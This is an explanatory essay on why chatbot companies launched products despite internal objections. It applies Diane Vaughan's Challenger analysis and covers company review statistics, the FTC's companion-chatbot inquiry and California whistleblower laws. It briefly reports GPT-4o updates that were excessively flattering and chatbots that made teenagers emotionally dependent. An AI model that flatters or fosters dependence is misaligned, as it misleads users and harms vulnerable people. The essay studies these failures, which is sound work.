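The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a well-known explanation of how organisations come to ignore warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket.

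Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design was supposed to prevent any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. After the next safe landing, the damage began to seem normal, and the engineers judged later, worse damage by this looser standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe, and she rejected the popular view that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

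Her explanation fits a chatbot launch only if the firm had a standard, departed from it several times without obvious harm, and came to regard the departures as acceptable. Most of the 12 cases don't meet these conditions. Google relaxed its approach within months of ChatGPT's release, and its leaders discussed the change openly among themselves. At xAI, safety staff kept warning that the image tools were dangerous, while Musk reportedly disliked restrictions. At both companies, leaders seem to have made a deliberate choice that others recognised as risky at the time.

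The GPT-4o updates better fit the idea that testers' standards slip over time. OpenAI released several in a year, and a version from March 2025 was already too flattering. Testers of the later April version found it only slightly off. If they had come to regard some flattery as normal, a further increase would have seemed small. This is plausible, but nobody can check it because there is no public record of what testers said about each earlier update.

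Snap's form superficially resembles Vaughan's case, since the same alarming entry passed through four versions without stopping anything. But Vaughan's engineers examined the damage each time and argued about what it meant, while Snap said its staff hadn't noticed the word "high". If so, inattention explains Snap's case better than a changing idea of acceptable risk.

Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" applies more directly here. She used the term for the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep information from the people who need it. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. Their managers withdrew the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it, and the most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute. At Google, a manager removed the reviewers' recommendation to block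 Bard before senior leaders received the analysis, and it is still unclear whether those leaders heard about it another way. Leaving one sentence out of a summary can keep a warning from senior leaders even if nobody has become used to danger.

Vaughan could trace the O-ring decisions from flight to flight because investigators had opened NASA's files. Researchers would need similar records from a chatbot firm to test her theory properly. Without them, it is easy to call any bad launch "normalisation of deviance" in hindsight.

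### What Google and Microsoft count

The firms are much better placed than outsiders to say how often internal objections change a launch. Microsoft, which publishes the number of reviews it conducts, says it has handled over 1,900 submissions for Sensitive Use review since 2019, about a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30 percent of the latest cases were systems built for particular customers, so the figures are not a count of consumer launches.

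In its account of these reviews, Microsoft doesn't say how many products reviewers refused or delayed, or how often a decision owner approved one over an objection. Its detailed examples show teams finding a risk, reducing it and then releasing the product. They are useful evidence that reviews lead to changes, but Microsoft chose which examples to include. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications.

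Google describes the forums that review its launches but gives no number of reviews, refusals, delays or overrides. It publishes a count of its red-team exercises, but that count doesn't show whether a bad result has ever stopped a launch.

Meta probably has better records than it publishes. The federal order on its privacy reviews requires it to record every result, but the public doesn't see those records.

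A published refusal rate would still be hard to interpret. If a firm refused 25 of the 2,500 products it reviewed, its reviewers might be weak, or its product teams might know the rules so well that they drop dangerous ideas before review. The number of serious objections, with the outcome of each, would be much more informative. Some hospitals keep "good catch" logs of errors that staff stopped before a patient was harmed. A similar log at a chatbot company would record the successful objections that drew no publicity, which are missing from the 12 cases, and the company could publish totals without revealing its unreleased products.

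### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC used this power to send orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Microsoft. The commissioners approved the orders 3–0, according to the FTC.

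The agency asked how the companies develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they enforce their own rules, including age limits. The answers could show how reviews normally work at several firms, including reviews that nobody complained about. That would largely avoid the bias towards scandals, but a company can describe its testing without mentioning that a tester objected.

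The FTC had not published the inquiry's findings by 23 June 2026, when *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described the report as forthcoming. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, told Miller and Swift that the report could give lawmakers empirical evidence for a debate that depended heavily on anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and that it would inform the agency's enforcement strategy. These studies can take years. The agency ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

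### Whistleblower protection

A trust-and-safety worker told Ali and colleagues that he left a company partly because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower. He realised there were "really no protections in place for me". Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given whistleblower protections to some employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models.

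SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the firm, that it has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

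"Catastrophic" here covers only single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers emotionally dependent doesn't fit this definition, even if the total harm is large.

Almost none of the 12 objections would qualify for protection under SB 53. The closest is the complaint about rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024, because those tests looked for catastrophic risks. But the law didn't exist yet, and the employees expected the model to pass. The doubts about Bard's false answers, ChatGPT's flattery, Meta's companions and OpenAI's adult mode were ordinary product objections, so the law would not have protected the people who raised them.

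California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers many more employees. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, even if only to a supervisor, so its usefulness depends on what the law requires of chatbots. Since January 2026, another state law, SB 243, has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. An employee who reports that the protocol is missing has a good claim to protection, but one who reports that the chatbot is bad for lonely people despite having the protocol probably doesn't.

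Both whistleblower laws restrict what a company may do to the employee, but neither requires the company to answer the objection before launching the product.
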